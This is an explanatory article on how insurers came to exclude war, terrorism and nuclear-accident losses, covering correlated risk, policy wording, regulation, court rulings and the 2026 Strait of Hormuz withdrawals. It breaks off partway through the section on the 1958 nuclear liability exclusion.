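# How insurers excluded nuclear, war and pandemic losses, and whether catastrophic AI is next

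## What is an insurance exclusion, and why are some written into almost every policy?

An insurance exclusion is a term that removes a cause or kind of loss from what a policy would otherwise cover. Nearly every policy has several. Most deal with ordinary matters, such as insect damage, or damage to a car that a separate car policy covers. A handful deal with events that could affect a great many policyholders at once. War exclusions date back to at least the 1860s, when a fire policy included one, according to Insurance Journal's *Why Is THAT Excluded?* (2017). Insurers later added exclusions for nuclear accidents and, since COVID-19, pandemic disease. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had a standard exclusion for generative AI that they can add to their liability policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026),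 a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### How a policy gives cover and takes it away

Under an insurance policy, the policyholder pays a small, certain sum, the premium, and the insurer takes on the risk of a large loss. *Paying the Price* (Kunreuther 1998), a study of disaster insurance in the United States, separates property insurance from casualty insurance, which is mostly liability cover. A property policy pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burned warehouse, while a liability policy pays what the policyholder owes to others, such as a customer injured by a falling shelf. American businesses usually buy liability cover as a commercial general liability (CGL) policy.

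A peril is a cause of loss, such as fire or theft. A named-perils policy covers only the perils it lists, while an all-risks policy covers every cause of loss except those it excludes. Property insurance moved from lists towards all-risks cover over about a century. American fire insurers first sold windstorm cover separately, as "tornado insurance". In 1930, as Kunreuther recounts, they began to offer one supplementary contract for tornado, explosion, riot and aircraft damage, and soon added hail and motor vehicle damage. The legal scholar Abraham (2021), in *“Incomplete” Insurance Coverage*, treats this bundling as marketing, in which an insurer that already has a customer for one risk adds related risks to make the policy more attractive.

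Exclusions became much more important when policies moved from listing the perils they covered to all-risks wording. A policy that lists perils does not cover one that nobody thought about, but an all-risks policy covers it until someone writes an exclusion. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning cover that exists only because the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes a risk. Affirmative cover is cover that a policy grants expressly.

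Insurers usually change a policy's scope by attaching an endorsement rather than rewriting the whole policy. An endorsement is a form that alters the standard terms, often by adding an exclusion. A write-back can restore part of the excluded cover, usually for an extra premium. For example, the standard American commercial general liability (CGL) policy excludes pollution, but Abraham notes that a business may be able to buy back some of that cover by endorsement. Whether a policy covers a loss therefore depends on the grant of cover, the exclusions and any write-backs.

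### Why losses that arrive together are different

Abraham identifies several reasons why insurers exclude risks. Some exclusions guard against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured. For example, no policy covers a loss that the policyholder intended. Others guard against adverse selection, the tendency of people at high risk to buy the most cover. Home policies exclude earthquakes partly because few homeowners face a serious earthquake risk, and identifying them would cost more than it was worth. Other exclusions prevent two policies from covering the same thing. These reasons explain little of why insurers exclude war, which Abraham attributes to correlated loss and uncertainty.

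If an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in any year, its expected losses are 10,000 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $10 million a year, or $1,000 a policy. This average is the same whether or not the losses tend to happen together.

If the losses are independent, like kitchen fires in different towns, the insurer should expect 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims. Ten claims come to about $1 million, a tenth of the expected total. An insurer with $13 million on hand would run short in fewer than two years out of a thousand. If it doubles the number of policies, the expected total doubles but the standard deviation rises by only about 40%. This effect, the law of large numbers, makes fire insurance a workable business.

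Now suppose that a single event triggers every policy. On average, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The expected annual payout is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is now about $100 million. If the insurer charges each policyholder the expected $1,000, it needs a century of premiums to collect the $1 billion, and the event may come in the first year. Selling more policies increases the potential loss, which would be $2 billion with 20,000 policies.

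Real perils fall between these extremes, and even a small correlation can make an insurer's total losses much more variable. If ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two of n policies, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the losses were independent. With 10,000 policies and a ρ of 0.01, the standard deviation grows tenfold, to about $10 million, which is as much as the insurer expects to pay in the year.

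Correlation also makes the 1% estimate hard to check. With independent losses, the insurer sees about 100 claims every year and soon learns whether its price is right. If a single event causes all the losses, there is a 61% chance that 50 years pass without a claim, and the insurer learns almost nothing. Kunreuther makes this point about earthquakes and hurricanes, for which records are too short to give a reliable average loss. Abraham calls the problem uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who reserved the word "risk" for chances that someone can quantify. Abraham cites war as an example of both correlation and uncertainty.

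Even fire can destroy many insured buildings at once. The great New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business. Consumerist's *There's Some Weird Stuff In Your Homeowner's Insurance Policy* (2014) reports that a typical American home policy covers a house destroyed by a missile in peacetime, but not one destroyed by a missile during a declared war. The damage to the house is the same, but in a war many more houses are likely to be destroyed.

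One event can cause losses across many of an insurer's policies, a build-up that insurers call accumulation. Accumulation limits their capacity, the most they are willing to put at risk on one policyholder or event. When capacity runs out, insurers may form a pool to jointly cover a risk that none of them will carry alone, or a government may provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover.

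### How reinsurers pass an exclusion down

Before they exclude a correlated peril, insurers can try to share it. They do so mostly through reinsurance treaties, in which another insurer takes a share of a whole class of their policies. Kunreuther gives the example of a treaty for losses between $50 million and $100 million from one disaster. The insurer pays the first $50 million, the reinsurer pays the next $50 million, and the insurer pays anything above that. But a reinsurer has treaties with many insurers, so the same event brings it claims from all of them. Reinsurers therefore tend to be hit hardest when losses accumulate, and they can be the first to withdraw.

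After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers moved to exclude terrorism before primary insurers (those that sell directly to the public) could. Vagley (2001), testifying on behalf of primary insurers, told a Senate committee that more than two-thirds of annual reinsurance contracts renewed on January 1, and that reinsurers had already given notice that they would exclude terrorism or sharply reduce cover for it. State regulators do not control reinsurance wording, so reinsurers could do this without their approval. Primary insurers needed approval from each state, and until they had it, they risked owing customers terrorism cover that nobody would reinsure. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that insurers including AIG and Ace filed for terrorism exclusions in Illinois that autumn, in time to meet the state's deadlines for warning policyholders.

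The wording of an insurance policy can closely follow that of the reinsurance treaty behind it. Montana, for example, approved the industry's standard terrorism exclusion. According to Insurance Journal's *Calif. Won't Adopt Terror Exclusions* (2002), an insurer that wanted to offer more generous terms also had to submit its reinsurance agreement.

Insurers removed terrorism cover after terrorism had caused very large claims, which is called a loss-driven withdrawal. In an anticipatory withdrawal, they remove cover before the peril has caused claims on that scale.

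### Who writes the wording, and who approves it

The standard exclusion that Montana approved came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of the data company Verisk. ISO drafts model policies and endorsements, files them with state regulators for insurers and revises them as courts interpret them. It grew out of dozens of state and regional rating bureaus, according to Insurance Journal's *How Do You Know If It's an ISO Policy Form?* (2024), and even insurers that don't subscribe to it often use the same or similar language. Many businesses also require their suppliers to carry cover on ISO forms "or their equivalent". An exclusion that ISO adopts can therefore reach much of the American market quickly. By February 2002, more than 40 state regulators had approved a terrorism exclusion that ISO had released only weeks earlier, according to Canadian Underwriter's *U.S. insurers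 remain steadfast on terrorism exclusions* (2002).

That reach has led to litigation over how the wording is drafted. In 1988 a group of states sued 32 insurers, reinsurers, brokers and trade bodies, some of them in London, alleging that they had conspired to manipulate ISO's drafting to remove cover for claims that surface many years after the harm. The defendants settled in 1995 for $36 million and accepted a five-year injunction, according to a case summary from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

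London's equivalent of ISO is the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at the Lloyd's insurance marketplace. It publishes model clauses that insurers elsewhere also copy. Lloyd's can go further than ISO and require an exclusion. *Understanding war, nuclear risk and related hybrid war and political risks exclusions* (Kilgour and Böhmer, 2023) describes the war exclusion as mandatory on every policy in that market unless the underwriter is specifically selling war cover.

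American states regulate policy wording in three main ways, listed state by state in *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a chart from the NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners. Under prior approval, an insurer may not use a form until the regulator accepts it. Under file and use, the insurer files the form first and may then use it unless the regulator objects. Under use and file, the insurer may start using the form and file it afterwards. In many prior-approval states, a form counts as approved if the regulator does not respond by a deadline. In New York, for example, a form takes effect if the regulator has not rejected it within 30 days.

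Regulators mostly look for unfair or confusing wording. Texas, for example, bars forms that are "unjust, unfair, inequitable, misleading or deceptive", according to the Texas Department of Insurance's filing standards. On its face, that test works better against a muddled exclusion than against a clear one that customers dislike, but a determined regulator can still reject a clear one, as California did with the terrorism wording.

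Business policies get the lightest review, and an exclusion in a large company's policy can take effect without any regulator having read it. Massachusetts and South Dakota exempt business policies from filing altogether, and Virginia and Pennsylvania exempt policies sold to large commercial buyers. In July 2026, NCOIL, a national council of state legislators with an interest in insurance, re-adopted a model law that would end filing for commercial policies in any state that enacted it (NCOIL, 2026).

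### How courts read an exclusion

When a claim reaches court, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and the judge reads ambiguous wording against the insurer.

The California Supreme Court's *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998) sets out who must prove what in a dispute over an exclusion. Chemicals had contaminated the soil and groundwater at the Palo Alto site where Aydin made electrical transformers, and its liability policies excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". The policyholder must first show that its loss falls within the basic cover, and the insurer must then prove that the exclusion applies. The court split four to three on who must prove the exception to the exclusion. The majority put that burden on Aydin, reasoning that the exception restores cover and that a company knows its own site better than a distant insurer does. By the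 same logic, a policyholder who relies on a write-back, a clause that restores some excluded cover, would have to prove that it applies.

Who must prove the cause of a loss depends on the type of policy. Under a named-perils policy, the policyholder must show that a listed peril caused the loss. Under an all-risks policy, the policyholder need not identify the cause, and the insurer must prove that an excluded peril was responsible. If nobody can establish the cause, the loss should therefore be covered under an all-risks policy but not under a named-perils one. When an insured cause and an excluded one combine, courts look for the proximate cause, meaning the one they treat as effective. The exception is a policy with an anti-concurrent causation clause, which excludes the loss if the excluded peril contributed to it at all.

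These rules can change. According to IRMI's *Burden of Proof in Coverage Litigation*, Texas courts long required policyholders to prove that an exclusion did not apply. The state has since moved that burden to the insurer.

Courts read doubtful wording in a policy against the insurer, because the insurer chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". In *Sincoff v. Liberty Mutual Fire Insurance*, a 1962 New York case, an insurer refused to pay for carpet beetle damage because the policy excluded "vermin". The court held that the insurer had to show that its reading of the word was the only fair one, not just a possible one, which it failed to do.

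Insurers rewrite exclusions in response to court rulings. The old pollution exclusion had an exception for "sudden and accidental" pollution. In the 1970s and 1980s, many courts read "sudden" to include slow leaks that nobody had expected, while others took it to mean abrupt. Abraham argues that this left insurers unable to price either the amount of pollution liability or how judges would interpret their wording. ISO responded by dropping the exception and excluding pollution almost entirely. According to GAO (1986), a report by the audit office of Congress, 39 states had approved the new forms by late September 1986. Pollution liability insurance then disappeared for a long time. When insurers began to sell it again for abrupt accidents, they defined "abrupt" by a number of days.

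## How did war come to be excluded from property, marine and aviation insurance?

Insurers took about two centuries to exclude war from ordinary policies, whereas they rewrote the pollution exclusion within a generation. They excluded war first from marine insurance, where it had once been among the main risks merchants insured against.

### How war left marine policies

From the seventeenth century until 1983, the London market insured ships and cargo on a document called the S.G. Form. It covered storms and other "perils of the seas", along with at least twelve perils that insurers would now class as war risks, by Miller's count in *The history of the war risks policy*, a chapter of a textbook on marine war cover. Kilpatrick notes in *Revisiting the Five-Powers War Risk Exclusion* (2024) that many early marine insurance cases concerned losses caused by human force, especially that of political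 adversaries.

Underwriters first excluded war from individual policies when war looked likely. In 1739, when relations between Britain and France were tense, one policy excluded "capture and seizure". Underwriters added many such exclusions by endorsement during the wars that followed, and shipowners could buy the missing cover from underwriters who wrote war risks. Miller reports that this business seems to have been very profitable. In 1780, however, enemy ships captured all but eight of a British convoy of 63, and the claims ruined several war-risk underwriters.

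French insurers began to exclude war from their ordinary policies around 1840 and to cover it by special agreement, according to Atlas Magazine, an insurance trade publication. They cited the rising value of ships and cargo and the decline in wars. With fewer wars, shipowners presumably had little wish to pay for war cover in every policy.

Lloyd's made the exclusion of war from marine policies general in 1898, when it resolved that every policy would carry a "free of capture and seizure" (FC&S) clause. The clause excluded capture, seizure and detention, and "all consequence of hostilities or warlike operations". Marine policies had previously covered war unless someone struck it out. Shipowners who wanted war cover now had to buy it back, and underwriters priced the two risks separately. Marine policies still covered piracy under the 1898 clause, but by 1938 it was also excluded.

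This arrangement was hard to follow because the S.G. Form still listed the war perils, the FC&S clause excluded them, and a separate war policy restored the cover. Kilpatrick's *Revisiting the five powers war risk exclusion* (2024), an earlier version of the same article, quotes the American judge Felix Frankfurter, who in 1953 compared interpreting such clauses to deciphering "obscure palimpsest texts". Lloyd's abandoned the old form in 1983. The new hull policy lists the perils it covers and excludes war in plain terms, and a separate set of clauses covers war.

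### Insurers stop covering war on land

British insurers wrote some war cover on land until 1936, when Lloyd's and the other insurers stopped, according to Maxted's *War in the 20th century and the impact on the insurance market*. On September 30, 1937, 300 companies of many nationalities agreed to refuse war risks, the Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune reported from London in *War Insurance* (1937). British insurers had made their agreement at the beginning of 1936, and it had been extended after Japanese bombing raids. From October 1, renewals in Britain would exclude the direct and indirect consequences of war, invasion and other hostilities.

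The companies told the press that war damage was not a proper subject for insurance, and that they had no means of estimating an economic premium. Abraham calls this second problem uncertainty. Insurers could not learn from past claims how likely a European war was or how much of a city modern bombers would destroy. Maxted writes that insurers were also reluctant because they had come to see war losses as inevitable, while insurance is meant for accidents.

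Marine underwriters worried instead about too much insured cargo accumulating in one place. They already excluded war from ordinary policies but still sold war cover separately, and it could continue while the goods were on a dock or in a warehouse. The Manawatu Standard's *War Risk* (1938) reported their conclusion that bombing could destroy so much cargo in certain ports that all the marine insurers together might not be able to pay the claims. Ships at sea are spread out, and an enemy has to find them one by one, but a port concentrates the cargo of many ships, and no single insurer can control how much of it arrives in the same week.

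Underwriters responded with the Waterborne Agreement, which applied to sailings from February 1, 1938. It limited war cover to the period from when the goods were loaded onto an overseas vessel until they left it, or until 15 days after it anchored at the final port, whichever came first. Goods waiting to change ships were also covered for 15 days. The agreement bound both insurers and reinsurers, whatever their nationality, so that no insurer could offer more cover and pass the risk on. Underwriters relaxed these limits during the war. In September 1948 the international union of marine insurers recommended returning to the original version, according to The Press' *Change in War Risk Insurance* (1948).

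### Governments take over in wartime

Governments had insured merchant ships against war well before 1936. The United States offered a form of war cover during the Civil War, and both Britain and the United States did so on a large scale in the First World War, when mines, torpedoes and air attacks created risks too great for private underwriters. The British government reinsured much of the hull cover that shipowners' mutual associations provided, and opened a State Insurance Office for cargo. It also requisitioned ships and promised to pay for their war losses, while the owners kept their ordinary marine insurance. Congress passed a War Risk Insurance Act in 1914, nearly three years before the United States entered the war, and in 1917 extended the scheme to crew members' deaths and injuries.

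Both governments revived these schemes in the Second World War. Private insurers now paid for marine losses and the state paid for war losses, but nobody could tell which risk had caused some losses. A ship that vanished in the Atlantic might have been sunk by a storm or a submarine. Before the war ended, the American government and the commercial underwriters agreed to split some of these "missing ship" losses equally.

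On land, the British government agreed at the start of the Blitz to pay for war damage to private property, but only after the fighting was over. According to Maxted, insurers acted as the government's agents, issuing about 18 million policies and collecting more than £300 million in premiums. In the First World War, private insurers had been able to pick the better risks and leave the worst to the state. This time they agreed not to undercut the government's rates.

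Aircraft often dropped their empty fuel tanks, which could damage buildings. Some owners removed this risk from their fire policies to lower their premiums, expecting the government to pay for the damage under its own cover, but it did not.

By 1949 American officials had concluded that the government would again have to provide insurance in any major war. The chairman of the US Maritime Commission wrote to Congress that only the government could do so, citing the scale of enemy action, the concentration of values, and the impossibility of predicting where and when attacks would come.

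### How private war cover survived at sea

Private insurers did keep selling war cover for ships, but the standard London war clauses let either side cancel on seven days' notice. The insurer also agrees to reinstate the cover if the parties settle on a new premium or new conditions before the notice expires. Cancellation is therefore mostly a way to raise the price mid-policy.

Insurers also vary the terms by place. The Joint War Committee, a London market body, identifies sea areas where the danger has risen, and insurers charge an additional premium for voyages there. *War Risk Insurance 2026* (2026), from the shipowners' insurer the Swedish Club, shows cancellation and area lists used together. On March 3, 2026, the club gave notice that it was cancelling its members' war cover for these areas from March 13. It reinstated the cover from the same minute, with Bahrain added to the list.

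The third protection is automatic termination, which ends the cover without notice if war breaks out between great powers. The first version, announced by 1949, named France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1959 insurers widened the trigger to war between any NATO member and either China or any Warsaw Pact member. Two years later they went back to named powers, adding China and "any other member of the British Commonwealth".

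The Commonwealth wording soon applied to a war nobody had designed it for, when India, a member, fought a border war with China in 1962. Kilpatrick quotes the textbook's view that this automatically ended war cover for ships, containers and cargo stored afloat, just as the Cuban missile crisis began. By 1963 insurers had dropped the Commonwealth from the clause, leaving five powers: Britain, the United States, France, China and the Soviet Union, now replaced by Russia. Insurers apply the clause "whether there be a declaration of war or not", but no British or American court has directly examined it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not trigger the clause, because it requires a war between two of the five.

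Governments made plans to provide cover when the clause took effect. In 1952 American officials began issuing standby policies that would start when private cover terminated and last up to 30 days, long enough to set up a full state scheme. When American marine insurers reissued the clause in 2023, they explained that claims from a war that triggered it might exceed the resources of the whole industry.

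### Aviation before and after September 11

Aviation insurers divide the risks much as marine insurers do, and their standard exclusion is a clause called AVN48B. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), an English judgment, describes how the clause works in a policy held by AerCap, the world's largest aircraft leasing company. The policy's first section covers all risks of physical loss except those AVN48B excludes, and its third section covers loss from a list of those excluded perils. The list begins with war and invasion but also includes strikes, sabotage, hijacking, terrorism, and seizure or detention by a government, so much of what aviation insurers call "war risk" can happen in peacetime.

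AVN48B also removes these perils from airlines' liability insurance. The AVN52 endorsement restores cover for most of them for an extra premium, but not for the hostile detonation of a nuclear weapon. Insurers can cancel the endorsement on seven days' notice, and it ends automatically if any two of the five powers go to war with each other.

After September 11, 2001, insurers gave that notice to airlines around the world. The attacks had shown that hijackers could use an airliner to cause damage on the ground worth many times the value of the aircraft. When the notices expired later that month, insurers offered the cover again, but limited it to $50 million for injury to people other than passengers and damage to their property. Airlines' leases and loans commonly required far more, so many airlines would have had to stop flying without help. Governments provided the missing cover within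 days. The United States set up a large insurance scheme for its airlines, and in December President Bush authorised government war cover for ships entering the Middle East. Congress dealt with terrorism cover for buildings separately, in 2002.

### What courts count as war

Insurers who rely on a war exclusion have to show that there was a war, and courts do not defer to governments or international law on that question. In 1939 the English Court of Appeal considered a ship's hire contract that the owner could cancel "if war breaks out involving Japan". Japan was bombing Chinese cities, but the Foreign Office would not say that a state of war existed. The court held that the owner could cancel because the words should have the meaning that business people would give them. In 1951 New York arbitrators reached a similar result about Korea, finding that the United States was involved in a war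 although President Truman denied it and American troops were fighting under the United Nations.

An English judge applied the same approach to an insurance policy in *Spinney's v Royal Insurance*. Looters had damaged shops in Beirut during the fighting of the mid-1970s, and the insurers relied on an exclusion for civil war. They too sought a statement from the British government, which the judge considered irrelevant. He looked for opposing sides with some coherence and common purpose, but found sporadic violence with no clear dividing lines, so the civil war exclusion did not apply.

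The leading American case, *Pan American v. Aetna* (1974), arose after hijackers acting for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine seized a Pan Am airliner in 1970 and blew it up on a runway in Egypt. The airline's all-risks insurers refused to pay. The federal appeals court in New York held that war meant hostilities between governments, or at least between bodies that governed in practice. The hijackers were agents of a "radical political group", so the war exclusion did not apply.

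English judges have been less certain that war needs a government on each side. A cruise line claimed for bookings it had lost after September 11, under a policy that covered acts of war. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim on other grounds, so what two of its judges said about whether the attacks were an act of war does not bind later courts. Lord Justice Rix noted the Taliban government's support for Al Qaeda and doubted that international law's idea of war between states was much help. Lord Justice Ward thought that no underwriter or customer watching the attacks would have called them an act of war.

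In *Universal Cable v. Atlantic Specialty* (2019), the courts had to decide whether "war" in an insurance policy had its ordinary or its technical meaning. A television company had been due to film a series in Jerusalem, but moved it out of Israel because Hamas was firing rockets at the city, and claimed the extra cost. The trial court used the ordinary meaning and ruled for the insurer, reasoning that any layperson would call the conflict in Gaza a war because it lasted 50 days, caused many casualties and involved a national army on one side. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed the decision. It held that the insurance trade used "war" in a special sense that required a sovereign or de facto sovereign on each side, and that Hamas was neither.

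The technical meaning helped the policyholder here because it was narrower than the everyday one. The American judges also left the question of Hamas's sovereignty to the executive branch, whereas the English judge in *Spinney's* had declined to let officials settle whether Lebanon was at war. At least in the western United States, a change in the government's foreign policy can therefore change which losses are excluded when an exclusion depends on who governs a territory.

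Insurers can avoid much of this argument by naming more perils. The list in AerCap's policy includes political or terrorist acts by anyone, "whether or not agents of a sovereign power". That wording would have applied to the Pan Am hijacking. Older wording has worked less well against new forms of attack. New Jersey courts, for example, refused to apply it to the NotPetya cyberattack.

When a war exclusion also lists many other perils, the word "war" itself may matter little, as the Russian aircraft litigation shows. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western companies ended their leases with Russian airlines, but many of the aircraft never came back. The case concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's summary of *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). Nobody doubted that there was a war, but the parties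 disputed who had kept the planes. If the airlines had kept them for commercial reasons, the all-risks insurers would pay. If the Russian government had held them, the war insurers would. AerCap, one of the lessors, preferred to claim on its all-risks cover because its war cover had an overall limit of $1.2 billion.

The evidence differed between airlines. Royal Flight returned 13 of its 15 Western-leased aircraft, and a contractor later said that the security service had threatened the airline's managers with prison. Royal Flight planned to fly the last two out on March 11, 2022, but could not get a permit. Smartavia's chief executive told a colleague that returning the planes would "kill his business", though he also said he would wait for the government's decision. Mr Justice Butcher concluded that all the aircraft were lost on March 10, when a Russian decree banned their export. The decree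 was a "restraint" or "detention" by a government, so the war insurers had to pay.

AerCap had sought roughly $2 billion under the all-risks section but recovered just over $1 billion, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal* (2026), a notice from a London barristers' chambers, reports that the Court of Appeal gave the war insurers permission to appeal in March 2026, including on whether the aircraft were truly a "total loss". Another trial, about the insurance that the Russian airlines had arranged themselves, was due to begin on October 5. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the reinsurers will argue that Russian law bars the leasing companies from claiming directly on that insurance.

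When there is plainly a war, English courts can apply a war exclusion to damage far from the fighting. In July 2026 the High Court rejected a €579 million claim by Nord Stream AG, whose gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea were ruptured by explosions in 2022, about 1,200 kilometres from the nearest fighting. According to *Six Guys and a Yacht*, a Brawl Street Journal blog post critical of the ruling, the policy excluded damage "directly or indirectly" caused by war. It also excluded damage by governments, but the court did not need to rely on that term.

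The blog traces the reasoning to two older cases. In 1916 a court applied similar wording to the death of an army officer killed by a train in England during a blackout, because the blackout was a wartime measure. In 1922 another court applied it to tobacco warehouses that burned in Smyrna after the Greek occupation, although nobody could establish who lit the fire. Under these rulings, the insurer must prove a specific link to the war, but not that the war was the main cause.

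### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Within hours of the United States and Israel attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, insurers in the separate market for marine war cover were sending cancellation notices to ships in the Gulf. Cover for a voyage had cost about 0.25% of a ship's value, and a broker at Marsh expected the price to rise by up to half, according to Mint's *Strait of Hormuz crisis*. The full increase would raise the premium for a $100 million ship from about $250,000 to $375,000.

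The shipowners' mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, followed on March 1. They cover owners' liabilities, such as injuries to crew, and together insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Several clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they would end certain war covers from March 5 in Iranian waters, the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit* (Schuler, 2026). Reinsurers had already withdrawn, so a club that kept the cover would have had to carry the risk alone. The West P&I Club gave this reason in its *Notice of Cancellation* (Mertens, 2026). The Japanese insurer MS&AD also suspended a range of war policies, according to *Ship insurers cancel war risk cover due to Iran conflict* (The Business Times).

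The withdrawal was narrower than the headlines suggested. The clubs cancelled cover for charterers and for owners who paid a fixed premium, along with some optional extensions, but left their main mutual cover in place. On March 5, the marine insurers' international union said that owners could still buy war cover one voyage at a time (Schuler, 2026, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*). The same article reports the Lloyd's Market Association's estimate of insurers' accumulated exposure in the Gulf and nearby waters, which was about 1,000 vessels with hulls worth more than $25 billion.

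War cover for crossing the Strait of Hormuz became harder to keep. Some clubs had cancelled war cover and offered to sell it back to shipowners. On March 12 the UK P&I Club told owners who had bought it back that it would end for Hormuz crossings on 24 hours' notice, because the club's reinsurers had given it the same notice (Beveridge, 2026, *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf*). President Trump had already ordered the American government to offer political risk insurance for ships in the Gulf.

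A lack of insurance probably did not stop the ships. Crossings had fallen from about 138 a day to as few as 28 by March 2, before the clubs' notices took effect. A maritime security centre warned that insurance might become the main constraint, but S&P Global's *Tankers take insurance at record premiums; yet stay away from Hormuz* (2026) found several owners who had paid for cover, in some cases at four times the earlier price, and still would not cross because they feared for their crews. The Lloyd's Market Association, which has an interest in saying so, also named safety as the primary reason that most ships stayed at anchor.

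War cover in the region has remained unsettled since. Shipowners were cautious about a deal between the United States and Iran to reopen the strait (Soon, *Shipowners Seek Clarity on Hormuz Deal as Waiting Flotillas Grow*, 2026). By June 22 oil and gas tankers were slowly returning (Tan, Chow and Saul, *Tanker Traffic Through Hormuz Picks Up After Slower Flows*, 2026). New attacks followed, and in early July some war underwriters advised owners to pause their voyages while others reviewed their terms (Claims Journal, *Sources*, 2026). The crossing was still dangerous in early October, when Longley described a captain who saw a blast in front of him and steered his 300-metre tanker around the ship ahead (*No Lights, No Radio*, 2026).

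## Why did insurers exclude nuclear accidents before any had produced a claim?

Insurers excluded war after paying for it for centuries, but they excluded nuclear accidents before the pools that took over the risk had received a claim. American insurers removed nuclear accidents from ordinary property policies in 1957 and from liability policies in 1958. They feared a loss larger than any they had seen, but the more immediate reason was that they had just promised the new pools as much money as they dared to risk and did not want to pay for the same accident again under their other policies.

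### Insurers pool their money

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors. Soon afterwards, companies began asking liability insurers about coverage limits of $50 million to $100 million, according to Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper from 1959. A policy for $10 million was then a major undertaking. Butler guesses that the whole market, in America and abroad, would have offered any one customer at most $20 million.

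The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw nuclear power, appointed a group of leading insurers to study the problem. They visited government installations and concluded that only pools could raise enough money. In the spring of 1956 the industry set up two liability pools, one for stock companies, which belong to shareholders, and one for mutual companies, which belong to policyholders. The stock pool invited every stock company listed in an industry directory as selling the relevant liability insurance, and asked members to commit at least $25,000 to each risk. By 1959 it had 141 members and could offer $46.5 million. The mutual pool added $13.5 million, for a total of $60 million. Pools also offered $60 million for damage to the plants themselves, so a single accident could cost insurers $120 million, according to McClure's 1968 *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*.

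American insurers had sent earlier pools only the risks they did not want, and those pools lost money. Members of the nuclear pools had to place all their American reactor business in them. About 30% of the liability capacity came from reinsurers, many of them abroad, so an accident in Iowa might cost an Australian insurance company money, as McClure notes.

### What a meltdown might cost

In March 1957 the AEC published a study of major reactor accidents, largely the work of Brookhaven National Laboratory. Butler, who admits that he did not understand most of it, reports its estimates for the complete meltdown of a large reactor. They ranged from 0 to 3,400 deaths, 0 to 43,000 injuries, and about $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage.

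The AEC's letter to Congress also included experts' views on how likely a serious accident was. Some thought the likelihood too uncertain to put a number on. Others had the same doubts but suggested a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each large reactor.

Damage of $7 billion averages $70,000 a year for each reactor at the higher odds and $7 a year at the lower odds. An insurer could easily have charged either amount, but $7 billion was more than a hundred times what the liability pools could pay. The pools could not have saved up for it either, since the stock pool expected to collect little more than $500,000 in premiums in 1959, about 1% of what it could lose on one policy.

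The pools had no claims on which to base a price. Butler describes their method as "flying by the seat of your pants". Their committees looked at how ocean liners and New York's suspension bridges were insured, but found nothing conclusive. They also considered what banks charged for standby loans, where the borrower pays for a promise of money it may never need. The usual fee was 0.25% to 0.5% a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. The pools' own quotes for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 to $364,000.

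Even if a large reactor had a one in 100,000 chance each year of using up the whole $60 million, the average loss would be $600 a year. Smaller accidents would add to that, but most of a six-figure premium must have paid insurers for keeping the money available.

Radiation also causes harm slowly, so a victim might develop leukaemia years after an accident, when witnesses had died and records had disappeared. If the pools had sold ordinary one-year policies, someone exposed over several years might have been able to claim on each year's policy. The pools therefore sold policies with no expiry date and a single limit for the life of the policy. Every payment reduced that limit, and so did the cost of investigating and defending claims, which ordinary liability insurers paid in addition to the limit.

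### Congress promises another $500 million

Reactor owners would not risk their own assets on losses above $60 million, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The Act required operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million above that. The Act capped total liability at the two amounts combined, $560 million. If claims exceeded that total, a court would divide the money among the victims. After the worst accident in the Brookhaven study, they would have received about eight cents for each dollar of property damage, even if nobody had claimed for an injury.

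Insurers did not oppose a government promise to cover losses above their own layer, but they were disappointed by how little insurance the AEC required for smaller reactors. The requirement was $150 for each thermal kilowatt of capacity, with a minimum of $250,000. Most private reactors in 1959 were small research machines, and Butler complains that they needed only about as much insurance as many people carried on their cars. He suggests that the pools might have closed if they had not made commitments to Congress about the larger reactors to come.

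The Act protected the operator and "any other person who may be liable". That included the reactor's designers and suppliers, and the owner of an aircraft that crashed into the reactor. The pools had to match this, so their standard policy for a nuclear site insured everyone who might be liable except the federal government. Victims would not have to wait while companies argued about whose fault the accident was. Businesses and individuals across the country therefore had nuclear liability cover they had never bought, which overlapped with their ordinary policies.

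### The liability exclusion of 1958

On March 1, 1958, insurers began attaching a nuclear exclusion called the "broad form" to businesses' liability policies. Pool members had an obvious reason to use it, and Butler thinks it almost certain that insurers outside the pools did too, because reinsurers put the same exclusion into their treaties as soon as the primary insurers acted. An insurer that left it out would probably have had to pay its nuclear losses without reinsurance. Reinsurers also needed the exclusion before they could safely support the pools, since they would otherwise have had to pay twice for the same accident, through the pools and through ordinary insurers.

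Butler reproduces a revised version from 1959, which he describes as clearer and somewhat more generous than the original. It has four paragraphs.

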